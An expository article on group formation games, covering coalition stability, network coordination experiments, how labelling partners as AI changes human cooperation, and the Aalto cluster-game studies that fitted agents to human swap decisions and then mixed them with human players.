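# Group formation in games played by people and autonomous agents

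## Coalitions, networks and machine partners: the basic concepts

A group formation game is a game in which players gain by joining others. Players choose whom to join and when to move, and in many versions they also bargain over how to divide what the group earns. *Individual and Group Stability in Neutral Restrictions of Hedonic Games* (2018) opens with three standard examples from the theory: politicians founding a party, countries entering an alliance, and students picking partners for a class project. In more recent experiments, some players are autonomous agents, which are computer programs that make their own moves. These range from simple rules fitted to recorded human choices to large language models. A group with both human and agent players is called a mixed group.

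The word "cooperative" has two unrelated meanings here. In game theory, it describes the rules of a game. *A Human Experiment Using a Hybrid Agent-Based Model* (Collins, Etemadidavan and Pazos-Lago, 2020) describes cooperative game theory as the study of self-interested players who can form coalitions and make binding agreements. A player who demands as many points as possible from partners is still playing a cooperative game, because the agreement is binding once the players have made it. In behavioural experiments, "cooperative" describes a person who gives something up so that others gain. Experimenters mostly measure this kind of cooperation in games without binding agreements, such as the prisoner's dilemma, where each of two players earns more by defecting whatever the other does, yet both earn less if both defect than if both cooperate.

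### What a coalition can earn

A coalition is a set of players who agree to act together and share what they earn. A cooperative game assigns each possible coalition *C* a value, *v*(*C*), which is the most its members can earn jointly. In the glove game, for instance, a coalition's value is the number of complete pairs its members can make from their pooled gloves. The values do not determine how members divide their earnings. An allocation is a list of payoffs, one for each player.

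Some allocations are stable and others invite players to walk away. Elkind, Chalkiadakis and Jennings, in *Coalition Structures in Weighted Voting Games*, give the standard test. An allocation *x* lies in the core if the payoffs add up to the value of the full set of players *I*, and if every coalition *S* already receives at least its own value:

$$\sum_{i \in I} x_i = v(I), \qquad \sum_{i \in S} x_i \ge v(S) \ \text{ for every } S \subseteq I.$$

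If a coalition receives less than its value, its members can leave, earn that value together and divide the extra amount so that each gains.

Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, gave three players 12 points to share. Any two players could settle the split without the third's consent, or all three could agree on one. A lone player is therefore worth 0, and any pair or the full trio is worth 12.

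Suppose players A, B and C agree on 4 points each. A and B together hold 8 but could take 12 as a pair, so they drop C and keep 6 each. C, now with nothing, offers A a split of 7 for A and 5 for C, which improves on what both had. B then offers C an even split of 6 each, which is again better for both. The bidding has no natural end, because in any split of 12 points somebody holds at least 4, so the other two hold at most 8 between them and can gain by dealing with each other. A split in the core would have to give at least 12 points to each pair: A and B, A and C, and B and C. Adding these three conditions counts every player twice, so the total would have to be at least 18. There are only 12 points, so the core is empty.

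The core of this game is empty because no player has a veto. Elkind and colleagues study weighted voting games, in which a coalition wins a prize when its members' combined weight reaches a threshold. Such a game has a non-empty core only if some player belongs to every winning coalition, and these veto players then take the whole prize. If A had a veto over the 12 points, the only allocation in the core would give A all 12. Elkind and colleagues also prove that letting the players split into smaller coalitions cannot make an empty core non-empty when the threshold exceeds half the total weight, as it does with three votes and a majority of two. A stable outcome can exist without a veto player when several coalitions can win at once. With weights of 1, 1 and 2 and a threshold of 2, the two light players can win one prize together while the heavy player wins another alone, and no one gains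 by leaving.

By any reasonable power index (a number that estimates how much a player can influence which coalitions win), the three players in the 12-point game have equal power, and any of them can still end up with nothing. In the experiment of Godazgar and colleagues, bidding could not go on forever because the points lost value steadily and were worthless after 120 seconds. A split became final once at least two players had held it for ten seconds. Of the 6,638 agreements with complete records, 57.8% included all three players. So although an empty core means that exclusion is always possible, it doesn't always happen. The theory also treats the players as interchangeable, but people don't treat each other that way. *An Experiment on Gender Representation in Majoritarian Bargaining* (Baranski, Geraldes and colleagues, 2024), which reports an earlier experiment with the same bargaining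 structure, found that women earned less than men, largely because alliances left them out and much less because they took smaller shares inside an alliance.

In a hedonic game, players have no payoff to divide, and each player ranks the groups it could belong to. Drèze and Greenberg introduced the idea in 1980. *Fractional Hedonic Games* (2017) gives its defining condition, which is that a player's preferences "do not depend on how the remaining players are grouped". Because players can't offer a partner a bigger share, stability depends entirely on who wants to be with whom, and there may be no stable grouping. Suppose A prefers B to C, B prefers C to A, and C prefers A to B, and all three would rather be in a pair than alone or in a group of three. Whichever pair forms, one member would rather be with the player left out, who would accept.

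The core accounts for several players leaving together. Where players move one at a time, theorists often use Nash stability instead, which requires only that no single player wants to switch groups. In another variant, a player cannot switch if doing so would hurt the group they want to enter. Which test fits depends on the experiment's rules, so two games about "joining a group" may have quite different stable outcomes.

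### Coordination with a partial view

Coalition theory in this form assumes that players know what every coalition could earn, but many real groups form with much less information. In a network game, each player occupies a node and typically sees only the neighbouring nodes, while the result depends on what all the players do.

The best-known early model of the problem can be run by hand. In *Dynamic Models of Segregation*, Schelling (1971) placed 138 pieces of two kinds at random on a board of 13 rows and 16 columns. A piece stayed put if at least half of its neighbours on the eight surrounding squares were of its own kind. Otherwise, Schelling moved it to the nearest empty square that met this condition, and he continued until no piece needed to move. At the start, the average share of like neighbours was 53% for one kind and 46% for the other. By the end of one run, the averages were about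 83% and 80%. The rule required only half, and an evenly mixed checkerboard would have satisfied it, but moves based only on the local neighbourhood did not produce that pattern.

Schelling concluded that "there is no simple correspondence of individual incentive to collective results". In *Tipping and Residential Segregation*, Zhang (2011) built a version of his model in which every agent prefers a mixed neighbourhood, and still found complete segregation almost all of the time. So if people in an experiment on mixed groups end up clustered on one side of a network and machines on the other, the pattern alone is poor evidence that anyone wanted it.

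Schelling's pieces followed a fixed rule, whereas Kearns, Suri and Montfort (2006), in *An Experimental Study of the Coloring Problem on Human Subject Networks*, used human participants. In two sessions with 55 students at the University of Pennsylvania, each participant controlled one node in a network of 38 nodes and tried to pick a colour that differed from those of all linked neighbours. The software offered only the minimum number of colours the network required. The group had five minutes and could not talk. They solved 31 of the 38 runs, and half of those 31 took 44 seconds or less.

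Performance depended heavily on the shape of the network, and six of the seven failures came on networks with a few highly connected hubs. Whether more information helped also depended on the shape. On ring-shaped networks, groups that could see every node's colour finished much faster than groups that saw only their neighbours. On networks with hubs, groups did worse with the full view and failed in all four runs. Kearns and colleagues suggest that overload or distraction may be the reason.

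The experimenters also ran a simple program on the networks that people had coloured. It repeatedly picked a node in conflict at random and gave it a colour that none of its neighbours had, or a random colour if there was none. Among the ring-shaped networks, the order of difficulty for the program was exactly the reverse of the order for people. The plain ring was the slowest of the four for people, at 144 seconds on average, but took the program the fewest colour changes (378). People finished the ring with two well-connected leaders in 41 seconds, while the program needed 8,797 changes. A program can therefore solve a coordination problem and still be a bad guide to how people solve it. On 181 occasions, a participant who had no conflict with any neighbour created one, which the program never did. Many participants later explained such moves as attempts to break a stalemate.

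That mismatch is one reason to build fitted agents, whose choice probabilities come from recorded human decisions. Bhattacharya, Takko and colleagues (2018), in *Group formation on a small-world*, built such agents for the cluster game, in which players of three colours swap places on a network until each colour forms one connected cluster. They place the game in the tradition of Kearns's experiments, Schelling's model and hedonic games.

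### Conduct, disclosure and label

Replacing a person with a program can change three things at once: how the player behaves, whether the other players believe it is a program, and whether it actually is one. The third can affect the other players only through the first two, because they respond to what they see and what they believe. But studies often change all three together and report a single difference.

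Disclosure means telling people which of their partners are machines. A label effect is a change in behaviour caused by calling a partner AI, with the partner's conduct held fixed. To measure one, experimenters must vary the label independently of the partner, which sometimes requires deception. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, cite a 2019 experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The experimenters paired participants with either a person or a bot and told them, truthfully or falsely, which it was. The bots were better than people at eliciting cooperation, but this advantage disappeared when participants were told that their partner was a bot. The bots' conduct increased cooperation while the label reduced it, so a study comparing only openly declared bots with openly declared people would have found no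 advantage and missed both effects.

In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) had groups of three people and one bot play ten rounds of a public goods game. Each player received 100 tokens a round and chose how many to put into a shared account. The software multiplied the total by 1.5 and divided it equally among the four, so a contributed token returned 0.375 to its giver and 1.5 to the group as a whole. They programmed the bot to always give everything, always give nothing, or match the group's previous average. With each strategy, some groups saw the bot labelled as human and others as AI. Any difference between two groups whose bots had the same strategy therefore comes from the label, apart from chance and the matching bot's reactions to its group.

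In Godazgar and colleagues' 12-point game, people made every move, but the screen presented some of them to their opponents as AI. Players did not know their own labels, so they could not adjust their behavior to match them. Random assignment makes "AI" and "human" players behave the same on average at the start, but differences can develop over the ten rounds because a person who keeps receiving poor offers may start to bargain differently. Those differences are a consequence of the label, but they mean that the later rounds combine opponents' first reaction to the label with the effects of that reaction.

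A label works only if participants believe it. In the bargaining experiment, 9.2% of those asked said they had doubted that the AI players were really AI. In the public goods experiment, 18.6% had at some point doubted the description of their group, but excluding them did not change the main findings.

The machine penalty is the lower cooperation that people often show towards a partner they believe to be a machine. A meta-analysis by Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2025), *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions*, found that people behave less prosocially towards agents than towards other people. According to *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), the penalty is clearest in games played once and without communication. In these games, people expect an AI partner to be as cooperative as a human one, yet they cooperate with it less and feel less guilt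 about exploiting it, so low expectations can't explain the difference. When the partner really is a machine and plays differently from a person, its behaviour may account for part of the measured gap. Only a design that holds the partner's behaviour fixed can show how much of the penalty is a label effect.

### What counts as one observation

Players in a group affect one another, so their decisions are not independent evidence. In the 12-point game, any two players' shares determine the third's, and one stubborn bargainer can affect all thirty of a group's player-rounds. When every member of a group receives the same treatment, *n* decisions carry about as much information as *n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones, where *m* is the number of decisions per group and *ρ* is the correlation between decisions within a group. With *m* = 30 and a modest *ρ* of 0.1, 3,000 decisions are equivalent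 to about 770 independent ones.

This is why Godazgar and colleagues, who planned for 2,000 participants, based their statistical power calculation on the roughly 666 trios those people would form. That number gave them a 90% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. By the same logic, Mutzner and colleagues overcount their independent observations. They report about 40 in each of their six conditions, but that is the number of people. Each group had three people, so each condition had about 14 groups. Groups are also hard to keep intact. One dropout ended the session for everyone in that group, and 246 of the 310 people who began the experiment finished the public goods game.

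Even whole groups may not be independent of one another if the same people play in several of them. Kearns and colleagues count runs, but all 38 runs drew on the same 55 students. Bhattacharya and colleagues recorded their nine cluster games in a single four-hour session with 30 volunteers, so a habit that spread in an early game could have affected every later one.

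## How people form groups in a network game of coloured clusters

In the colouring game of Kearns and colleagues, each person has to choose a different colour from their neighbours. *Counting Strict Gridlock on Graphs* (2026) describes colouring tasks as anti-coordination for this reason. Bhattacharya and colleagues, at Aalto University in Finland, started the players of their cluster game as close as they could to a finished colouring and asked them to make each colour form one connected group instead. They ran the experiment in August 2017, with human players only, and published the final version in 2019.

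### The rules of the game

The players occupy a grid, 6 by 4 for games with 24 players and 6 by 5 for games with 30. The edges wrap round, so a player at the left edge is next to one at the right edge and everyone has four neighbours. A few extra links connect distant parts of the grid, making it a small-world network, one with mostly local links and a few shortcuts. No player has more than five neighbours. Every node holds one player, so players can move only by swapping with someone, whereas Schelling's pieces moved into empty places.

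A third of the players are red, a third green and a third blue. Two players of the same colour belong to the same cluster if a path of linked players of that colour joins them. A player's cluster size is the number of players in their cluster, including that player. The game ends when each colour forms a single cluster, or after 21 rounds.

The colours take turns to make requests. In a red round, each red player may ask one green or blue neighbour to swap places, or may stay put. Players may not ask a neighbour of their own colour because such a swap would leave the state of the game unchanged, as Takko, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2021) explain in *Human-agent coordination in a group formation game*. Each player who receives requests then accepts one or refuses them all. Over 21 rounds, each player has at most seven chances to make a request and fourteen to receive one. Nobody can move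 twice in a round, but many pairs can swap at once, so a player may arrive beside a cluster just as another swap breaks it up.

Players cannot talk, and their screens show the following:

- the colour and cluster size of each neighbour
- their own cluster size
- the size of the largest cluster of each colour
- the average collective progress, which is the mean of those three largest sizes divided by the number of players per colour.

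The rest of the network appears in grey. In a 30-player game where the largest clusters have 10, 9 and 8 members, the average collective progress is (10 + 9 + 8)/30 = 0.9. Players' rewards depended on a score calculated from this number, so a red player gained as much from green's progress as from red's.

With this limited view, a player can judge fairly well how a swap would affect a neighbour, but has to guess how it would affect itself. Suppose a red player is considering a swap with a green neighbour. The red player can see everyone around its own spot, where the green player would land, but most of the surroundings of the green player's spot are hidden. The green player, in turn, can better judge the effect on the red player. A request followed by an acceptance combines the two views, and because the reward was collective, both players had a reason to act on what they could see of the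 other's gain.

### Fast progress, then a long search for the last places

The 30 volunteers played five games with 24 players and four with 30. They completed all five of the smaller games, in an average of 9 rounds. They completed three of the four larger games, in an average of 16 rounds, and ran out of time in the other.

In these games, the largest clusters grew quickly at first, and then players made fewer requests and accepted a smaller share of them. In one 30-player game, progress reached about 0.9 after eight rounds, which means that only about three players were outside the largest cluster of their colour. The group did not finish until round 21.

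The end of that game took so long because players had to risk breaking up finished clusters to help the last few people into place. In round 14, a green player swapped places with a red player who was cut off from the other reds, which broke up a complete green cluster of ten. Another green player, who had not moved, was left in a cluster of one for two rounds. The players then rearranged themselves and completed all three clusters.

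In *Human Matching Behavior in Social Networks*, Coviello, Franceschetti and colleagues (2012) also found that people could reach a good solution much faster than a perfect one. Participants had to pair up with neighbours on a network, and everyone earned the same reward if nobody remained single after five minutes. Groups of 24 formed almost all the pairs quickly, but the last pair could take far longer, and in four games it never formed. The players mostly followed a rule the paper calls prudence: a person with a partner does not leave unless an unmatched neighbour has proposed. Under this rule, the number of pairs can never fall. An equivalent rule in the cluster game, under which nobody ever made a cluster smaller, would have prevented the swap in round 14. Bhattacharya and colleagues used a model of the players' choices to study how cautious players should be in the cluster game.

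The researchers first checked whether play had changed over the session. They sorted each decision into one of eight types, according to whether three quantities were above or below half of their maximum: the player's own cluster size, the cluster size of the neighbour involved, and the average cluster size among nearby players of that neighbour's colour. They then compared how often each type occurred across the nine games. The differences were no larger than chance could explain for either requests (*p* = 0.15) or responses (*p* = 0.14). The smallest *p*-value, 0.07, came from comparing requests in the first five games with those in the last four.

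Fréchette (2006), in *Session Effects in the Laboratory*, points out that ignoring the correlation between decisions within a session mostly produces false discoveries, so the correlation is unlikely to have hidden real learning here. The coarse categories might have hidden some, since they would not show whether a player had learned to tell a cluster of 6 from a cluster of 9. The test rules out a large change of strategy, which was enough for Bhattacharya and colleagues to pool the nine games.

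### A model of who asks whom

The model is based on probability matching. Suppose one button pays on 70% of trials and another on the remaining 30%. Someone who wants the most money should always press the first. A probability matcher presses it 70% of the time and wins on only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of trials. Bhattacharya and colleagues assumed that players assign each option a probability of helping the game progress, then choose each option in proportion to that probability.

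Write *P*₀ for the estimated chance that staying put is helpful, and *P*ⱼ for the chance that a request to neighbour *j* is. The probability of asking *j* is *P*ⱼ divided by the sum over all the options, including staying. Dividing the top and bottom by *P*₀ gives

$$p_j = \frac{P_j/P_0}{1+\sum_k P_k/P_0}, \qquad p_{\text{stay}} = \frac{1}{1+\sum_k P_k/P_0}.$$

Only the ratios *P*ⱼ/*P*₀ matter, and these are the odds of asking *j* rather than staying. The model gives them the form

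$$\frac{P_j}{P_0} = \exp\left(\lambda + \alpha s_i + \beta s_j + \delta \bar{s}_j\right),$$

where *s*ᵢ is the player's own cluster size, *s*ⱼ is the neighbour's, and *s̄*ⱼ is the average cluster size of all the player's neighbours who share *j*'s colour, *j* included. All sizes are fractions of the maximum, so a cluster of 5 in a 30-player game counts as 0.5.

Bhattacharya and colleagues estimated the four coefficients by grouping the moments when players had the same cluster size and the same set of neighbouring cluster sizes. In each group they counted how often players asked a given kind of neighbour and how often they stayed. The ratio of the two counts estimates the odds of asking rather than staying, and they used logistic regression to find the coefficients that best reproduced these ratios. They fitted a second set, of the same form, to players' decisions to accept or refuse requests.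 In 70% of these cases the player had received only one request, so the researchers used only those cases. When two requests arrived together, the requesters' cluster sizes did not significantly affect which one the player accepted, so an agent built from the model picks one at random and then chooses between accepting and refusing it.

| Coefficient | Requests, 24 players | Requests, 30 players | Requests, all games | Acceptances, all games |
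|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ (constant) | 3.25 ± 0.59 | 2.61 ± 0.43 | 2.96 ± 0.34 | 2.70 ± 0.33 |
| α (own cluster) | −5.33 ± 0.71 | −4.06 ± 0.52 | −4.68 ± 0.41 | −4.15 ± 0.45 |
| β (other player's cluster) | −5.36 ± 1.58 | −3.80 ± 1.01 | −4.52 ± 0.84 | −4.39 ± 1.50 |
| δ (average cluster of that player's colour nearby) | 4.89 ± 1.89 | 2.91 ± 1.19 | 3.85 ± 0.99 | 4.76 ± 1.60 |

Players with small clusters tend to ask for a swap, because the constant λ is positive, and they become more reluctant as their cluster grows, because α is negative. With the 30-player values, each additional member of a player's cluster cuts the odds of any given request by about a third. Bhattacharya and colleagues use α to measure how players perceive risk.

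The other two coefficients describe the choice of partner. The negative β means that players prefer to ask someone in a small cluster, who has little to lose. The positive δ means that they ask someone more readily when other nearby players of that person's colour belong to large clusters. The person would stand beside these players after the swap, so δ reflects the part of the gain that the requester can see. If a neighbour is the only one of their colour in view, *s*ⱼ and *s̄*ⱼ are equal and the two effects nearly cancel (−3.80 + 2.91 = −0.89), so the size of that neighbour's cluster hardly matters.

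Suppose a red player in a 30-player game belongs to a cluster of 5 and has three neighbours of other colours: a green player in a cluster of 2, a blue player in a cluster of 4 and a green player in a cluster of 7. The average for green is 0.45 and for blue 0.4. With the 30-player coefficients, the exponents are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{green, 2:}\quad & 2.61 - 4.06(0.5) - 3.80(0.2) + 2.91(0.45) = 1.13\\
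\text{blue, 4:}\quad & 2.61 - 4.06(0.5) - 3.80(0.4) + 2.91(0.4) = 0.22\\
\text{green, 7:}\quad & 2.61 - 4.06(0.5) - 3.80(0.7) + 2.91(0.45) = -0.77
\end{aligned}$$

The odds of each request relative to staying are therefore 3.09, 1.25 and 0.46. Adding 1 for staying gives a total of 5.81, and dividing each term by this total gives probabilities of 0.53, 0.22 and 0.08 for the three requests and 0.17 for staying. The most likely choice is a request to the green player in the small cluster, because the swap would put that player next to the larger green cluster.

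The same formula covers both the growing inactivity of the later rounds and the late rescues, in which players occasionally break up a finished cluster for someone else's benefit. For a player in a complete cluster of 10 with two green neighbours, one alone and one in a cluster of 9, the model gives a 40% chance of a request to the isolated player, a 2% chance of a request to the other and a 58% chance of staying.

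Probability matching is a doubtful account of how players in the cluster game reason. In *Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy*, Saldana, Claidière and colleagues (2022) paid adults to predict which of several shapes would win on each of 240 trials. With two shapes, many participants chose the better one roughly as often as it won. With three, they came closer to choosing the best one every time, and players in the cluster game often have three or more options. The formula doesn't depend on probability matching, though. Bhattacharya and colleagues note that the same equation could describe a log-linear response model, in which people favour better options but choose with some noise. The coefficients summarise regularities in players' choices without establishing how players made them.

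### Games played entirely by fitted agents

Bhattacharya and colleagues then had the fitted agents play the game among themselves, using the coefficients from all nine games and running 500 simulations for each group size. With 24 agents, about 82% of the games finished within 21 rounds, and average progress at the end was 0.98. With 30 agents, 66% finished and average progress was 0.95, so on average only one or two agents ended up outside the largest cluster of their colour, even counting the unfinished games.

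People completed five out of five games and three out of four, which looks better, but there were too few games to tell. A group with an 82% chance of finishing each game would finish five in a row 37% of the time. Agents and people progressed at a similar pace and became less active in a similar way as the games went on. This is only a partial check because the coefficients came from the same games. However, the regression used only single decisions, so it did not force whole games to match.

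The agents needed one rule that did not come from the regression, because in the basic model, agents in large clusters sent requests to other agents in large clusters more often than people did. This happened because a smooth formula never reduces the chance of a bad move to zero. For example, if a player and their only neighbour of another colour both belong to complete clusters of 10, an accepted request can break up a complete cluster without helping anyone, yet the 30-player coefficients still give a 9% chance of a request. With six such players along the edge of a cluster, at least one would make a request in 42% of their colour's turns.

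Bhattacharya and colleagues therefore added a "stability rule" that bars requests between two agents whose clusters both exceed 60% of the maximum size, which means 7 or more members in a 30-player game. Large clusters can still break up when the request comes from someone in a small one. To test the rule, they varied the share of requests between large clusters that the software blocked, from none to all. Blocking them raised the share of completed games and hardly changed the average progress. The figures of 82% and 66% come from simulations with the full rule, so they reflect both the fitted choices and this hand-added correction.

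The researchers also used simulations to test how bolder or more careful players would have done. They varied α for requests in games of 30 agents and kept the other coefficients fixed. When α was close to zero, agents left large clusters too easily, and when it was strongly negative, they stopped moving and isolated agents remained stuck. The agents did best with α near −5, close to the value from the human games, −4.68 ± 0.41. Players' caution when accepting requests made little difference.

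Coviello and colleagues also found some support for caution in the pairing game. Simulated populations performed poorly when nobody was prudent, and making only some members imprudent brought no significant improvement.

People did less well at using what they could see of their neighbours. Bhattacharya and colleagues gave β and δ equal strength and opposite signs, then strengthened both together. As the coefficients rose above the human values, the agents progressed further and finished more games. People tended to ask the right neighbour, but a group that did so more consistently would have finished more often. *Study on modelling human behavior in cooperative games*, an Aalto master's thesis about the same experiment, also contrasts nearly optimal risk perception with less than optimal decisions.

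Both findings depend on treating all players as identical. Bhattacharya and colleagues also fitted versions of the request model in which each participant could have a different constant and different coefficients. This improved the fit and made the typical coefficients stronger. In the rescaled units of that analysis, α went from −1.36 to −1.99, β from −1.55 to −1.93 and δ from 1.05 to 1.17. Averaging over people who differ makes them look less responsive than they are. So part of the apparent neglect of neighbourhood information probably comes from the pooling, and the typical player was also more cautious than the pooled α implies. The match with the optimum applies to a population of identical agents and does not establish that each person judged the risk correctly.

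### What a fit to thirty people can show

The standard errors in the table describe how precisely the data determine the coefficients for these 30 people on that day. They cannot include variation between sessions, because all nine games came from a single session. Fréchette distinguishes two sources of such variation. Some is present from the start, as when a participant asks a question during the instructions and the answer may affect how everyone plays. The rest develops as participants watch and imitate one another.

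No statistical adjustment can fill this gap. *Clustering Standard Errors at the "Session" Level* makes the general point that grouping errors by session does not remove features specific to a session, and recommends that the design of the experiment determine the grouping. The remedy is to recruit more groups. *Bringing Leaders of Network Sub-Groups Closer Together Does Not Facilitate Consensus* (2024), which reports an online game where players had to agree on red or blue, used 18 separate groups of 16 people in each condition, enough for researchers to see how much groups differ under identical rules.

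Bhattacharya and colleagues accept that another set of participants might produce different coefficients, although they expect the overall behaviour to remain close to optimal. The signs of the coefficients are the most reliable part of the result, because each is the same in the 24-player and 30-player games, for requests and for acceptances, and each makes sense given what a swap does on the network. The sizes are less certain, and so is the claim that people's caution is optimal, since it relies on a single number being near the peak of a simulated curve. The result also may not apply to other networks. The researchers chose this one partly because simulations showed that players could finish on it in time. In preliminary simulations, networks with separate communities created bottlenecks, and adding colours always made the game take considerably longer.

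The coefficients also reflect the players' goals. These people earned more when any colour advanced, so an agent fitted to their choices will sometimes leave a large cluster to let a player of another colour through, whatever its partners want. Takko and colleagues later placed such agents in games with people whose rewards favoured their own colour.

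## What changed when agents joined the cluster game

Takko and colleagues ran their mixed games in 2018 and published the results in 2021. Thirty volunteers played 13 games in a four-hour session. In four of the games, every player was human, and in the other nine, half of the players were agents.

The researchers did not tell the volunteers about the agents until the session was over, and nothing on the screen distinguished an agent from a person. Any effect the agents had on how people played therefore came from how the agents behaved, not from people knowing that agents were playing.

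### A reward that was only partly selfish

The board had 30 places and ten players in each of three colours, and the swapping rules were the same as in 2017. Games now lasted at most 15 rounds instead of 21, so each player had at most five turns to make a request and ten to receive one. Players had started almost completely scattered in 2017, but the new starting positions already contained some clusters. In one mixed game, the largest starting clusters were 7 for red, 4 for green and 2 for blue. No colour started any game with a cluster of 9 or more.

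All players of a colour had the same score, which depended on the largest cluster of each colour:

| Condition | Points |
|---|---|
| The player's own colour has a cluster of 6 or more | 5 |
| The player's own colour has a cluster of 9 or 10 | 7 more |
| Another colour has a cluster of 9 or 10 | 4 for each such colour |

Players lost the points for a cluster if it shrank below the required size. The maximum score was 5 + 7 + 4 + 4 = 20, and 8 of those points depended on the other two colours. The master's thesis *Study on modelling human behavior in cooperative games* calls the reward "individualistic", and Takko and colleagues designed it to push players towards a more selfish strategy. But a red player scored 20 only if green and blue also had clusters of at least 9, in which case the green and blue players scored 20 too. All three colours therefore had the same best outcome, and their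 interests differed only before they reached it, when somebody had to risk a good cluster to let another player through.

The thresholds made the risk of leaving a cluster depend heavily on its size. Suppose a player leaves their colour's largest cluster without splitting it. If it had 7, 8 or 10 members, nobody loses a point. If it had 6, everyone of that colour loses 5 points. If it had 9, everyone of that colour loses 7 and everyone else loses 4. Under the 2017 reward, each member lost from a largest cluster lowered the group's progress by the same small amount.

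Volunteers played in series of up to three games. They received one cinema ticket per series for taking part and a second if they collected at least 27 points. A player whose own colour succeeded twice while the others failed would have only 24 points after two games, so earning the second ticket in two games required points from another colour. After a perfect first game, a player needed 7 more points, which the 8 points from the other two colours would cover even if the player's own colour formed no useful cluster. Players who had started well therefore had less reason to favour their own colour as a series went on.

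### Four ways to fill thirty places

Takko and colleagues compared four set-ups, which they labelled A to D:

| Set-up | Composition of the three colours | Games | Requests per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | All human | 4 | 61 |
| B | Five people and five agents in every colour | 5 | 90 |
| C | One colour of people, one of agents, one half and half | 4 | 86 |
| D | All agents | 100 simulations | 61 |

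All 30 volunteers first played set-up A together. The researchers then split them into two sets of 15, and one set played B while the other played C. Agents filled the remaining 15 places in each game. They used the model fitted to the 2017 games, including the rule that stopped two agents in large clusters from requesting a swap with each other.

The all-human groups scored the full 20 points in all four games before the rounds ran out. They also formed complete clusters of ten, although clusters of nine would have scored as much. In B, C and D, the average score was still below 20 after 15 rounds, and it was lowest in B. It is hard to say how much lower, because Takko and colleagues call B's performance "significantly lower" at one point, describe the difference between B and C as minor at another, and end by reporting "a hint" that B's composition did worse.

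The gap looks smaller when measured by how quickly players earned their cinema tickets. Each set-up had two series of games, and the researchers skipped the third game of a series if the players already had the 27 points they needed. Nobody could collect 27 points in one game, so each set-up needed at least four games. A and C each took four, and B took five. The people in C therefore earned their tickets in as few games as the all-human groups in A, despite scoring fewer points.

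This stopping rule also makes B's average harder to interpret. The fifth game took place because one series had gone badly, and some of its players had earned their ticket before it began. Those players had nothing more to gain from points, which may have made them less careful.

The comparison between A and D is less clear than A's perfect record suggests, because A had to succeed only four times, whereas an average over 100 simulations reaches 20 only if every simulation does. The round limit may also have made the game harder for the agents. Takko and colleagues chose 15 rounds based partly on the average time that a different kind of agent, trained directly on the new points, took to finish. The agents they then used were based on people who had been playing a 21-round game. Breaking up a cluster to rescue someone sets players back at first and helps only after several rounds, and these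 agents made such moves at a pace suited to a longer game.

### More requests and fewer points

Takko and colleagues had expected mixed groups to be faster than people alone. People are cautious about leaving a good cluster, and simulations before the experiment gave the researchers reason to think that agents would get players moving. They also cite a 2017 experiment by Shirado and Christakis in which bots that sometimes moved at random helped people coordinate.

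The agents did increase the number of requests, from 61 per game in A to about 90 in B and 86 in C. But the extra requests did not lead to more points, and the paper reports that the prediction was wrong, at least for this model of agent.

The explanation Takko and colleagues propose is that the agents were too active and were pursuing a different goal. They kept working towards complete clusters of ten and, in doing so, broke up clusters of 6 or 9 that were earning points. The formula behind the agents makes this plausible. Take an agent whose only neighbour of another colour is isolated, in a cluster of 1. With the coefficients from all nine of the 2017 games, the model gives these chances that the agent will request a swap:

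| Agent's own cluster | Chance of a request | Points its colour loses if it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 52% | 5 |
| 7 | 41% | 0 |
| 9 | 21% | 7 |
| 10 | 14% | 0 |

The agent's chance of leaving a cluster falls smoothly as the cluster grows because the 2017 reward had no thresholds. The agent is therefore more likely to leave a cluster of 6 than one of 7, and a cluster of 9 than one of 10. Under the new points, the reverse would be better. The stability rule does not help, since it applies only when both clusters have more than 6 members.

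The request totals are weaker evidence that agents are overactive than they seem. Games in set-up A ended as soon as everyone had 20 points, but mixed games more often ran longer, and longer games contain more requests. If an all-human game ended after ten rounds, its 61 requests would be 6.1 per round, about the same rate as 90 requests over fifteen rounds. In the simulations, 30 agents playing without people made no more requests per game than 30 people did, which also suggests that agents are not overactive by nature.

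It is fairer to compare people and agents within the mixed games, where both had the same number of rounds. Takko and colleagues report that people sent 591 requests over all 13 games. About 244 of these came from the four games in set-up A (4 × 61), which leaves 347 for the nine mixed games. Those nine games had about 794 requests (5 × 90 + 4 × 86), so the agents must have sent around 447. With equal numbers of each, agents made nearly 30% more requests than people.

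The agents were more active than the people they played with, but they also made more requests in the mixed groups than in the simulations: about 50 per game, compared with about 30 for every 15 agents. They followed the same rule in both, so some of the increase must come from the situation. When clusters keep breaking up, more agents end up in small ones, where the rule makes them more likely to ask for a swap, and their requests may break up still more clusters. High activity could therefore be a result of a game going badly as well as a cause.

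The mixed groups' results could also have causes other than differing goals. Takko and colleagues say that the agents did better among themselves than with people, and take this as a sign that two strategies in the same game can interfere with each other. That claim depends on the mixed groups scoring below both the all-human and all-agent groups. If they had scored between the two, the simplest explanation would have been that the agents were weaker players. But the evidence that they scored below both comes from comparing nine games with a simulated average, and nine games from two sets of people could easily fall somewhat below that average by chance.

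### People guarded their requests and relaxed their acceptances

To see whether people played differently, Takko and colleagues measured how often each person moved when they could. A player's activity is the number of requests they made divided by the number of times they could have made one. Because activity is a rate, it does not increase just because a game lasts longer. The researchers calculated a separate figure for accepting requests.

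They then calculated the same ratio for each cluster size *s*:

$$a_i(s) = \frac{N_i(s)}{\mathcal{N}_i(s)},$$

where 𝒩ᵢ(*s*) counts the occasions when player *i* was in a cluster of size *s* and could act, and *N*ᵢ(*s*) counts the occasions when the player did. Someone who has four chances to make a request from a cluster of 9 and takes one of them scores 0.25. Takko and colleagues call this ratio "risk averseness", but the name is misleading, since a high value means that the player is willing to move and a low value means caution. The paper's conclusion that people became "less risk averse" alongside agents corresponds to a higher ratio.

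Players' overall activity did not differ significantly between the set-ups. In every set-up, people made fewer requests as their cluster grew, much as they had in 2017, but their acceptances no longer fell steadily. They became more willing to accept a swap once their cluster had passed a size that earned points, and they accepted swaps more readily in the mixed games than in the all-human ones.

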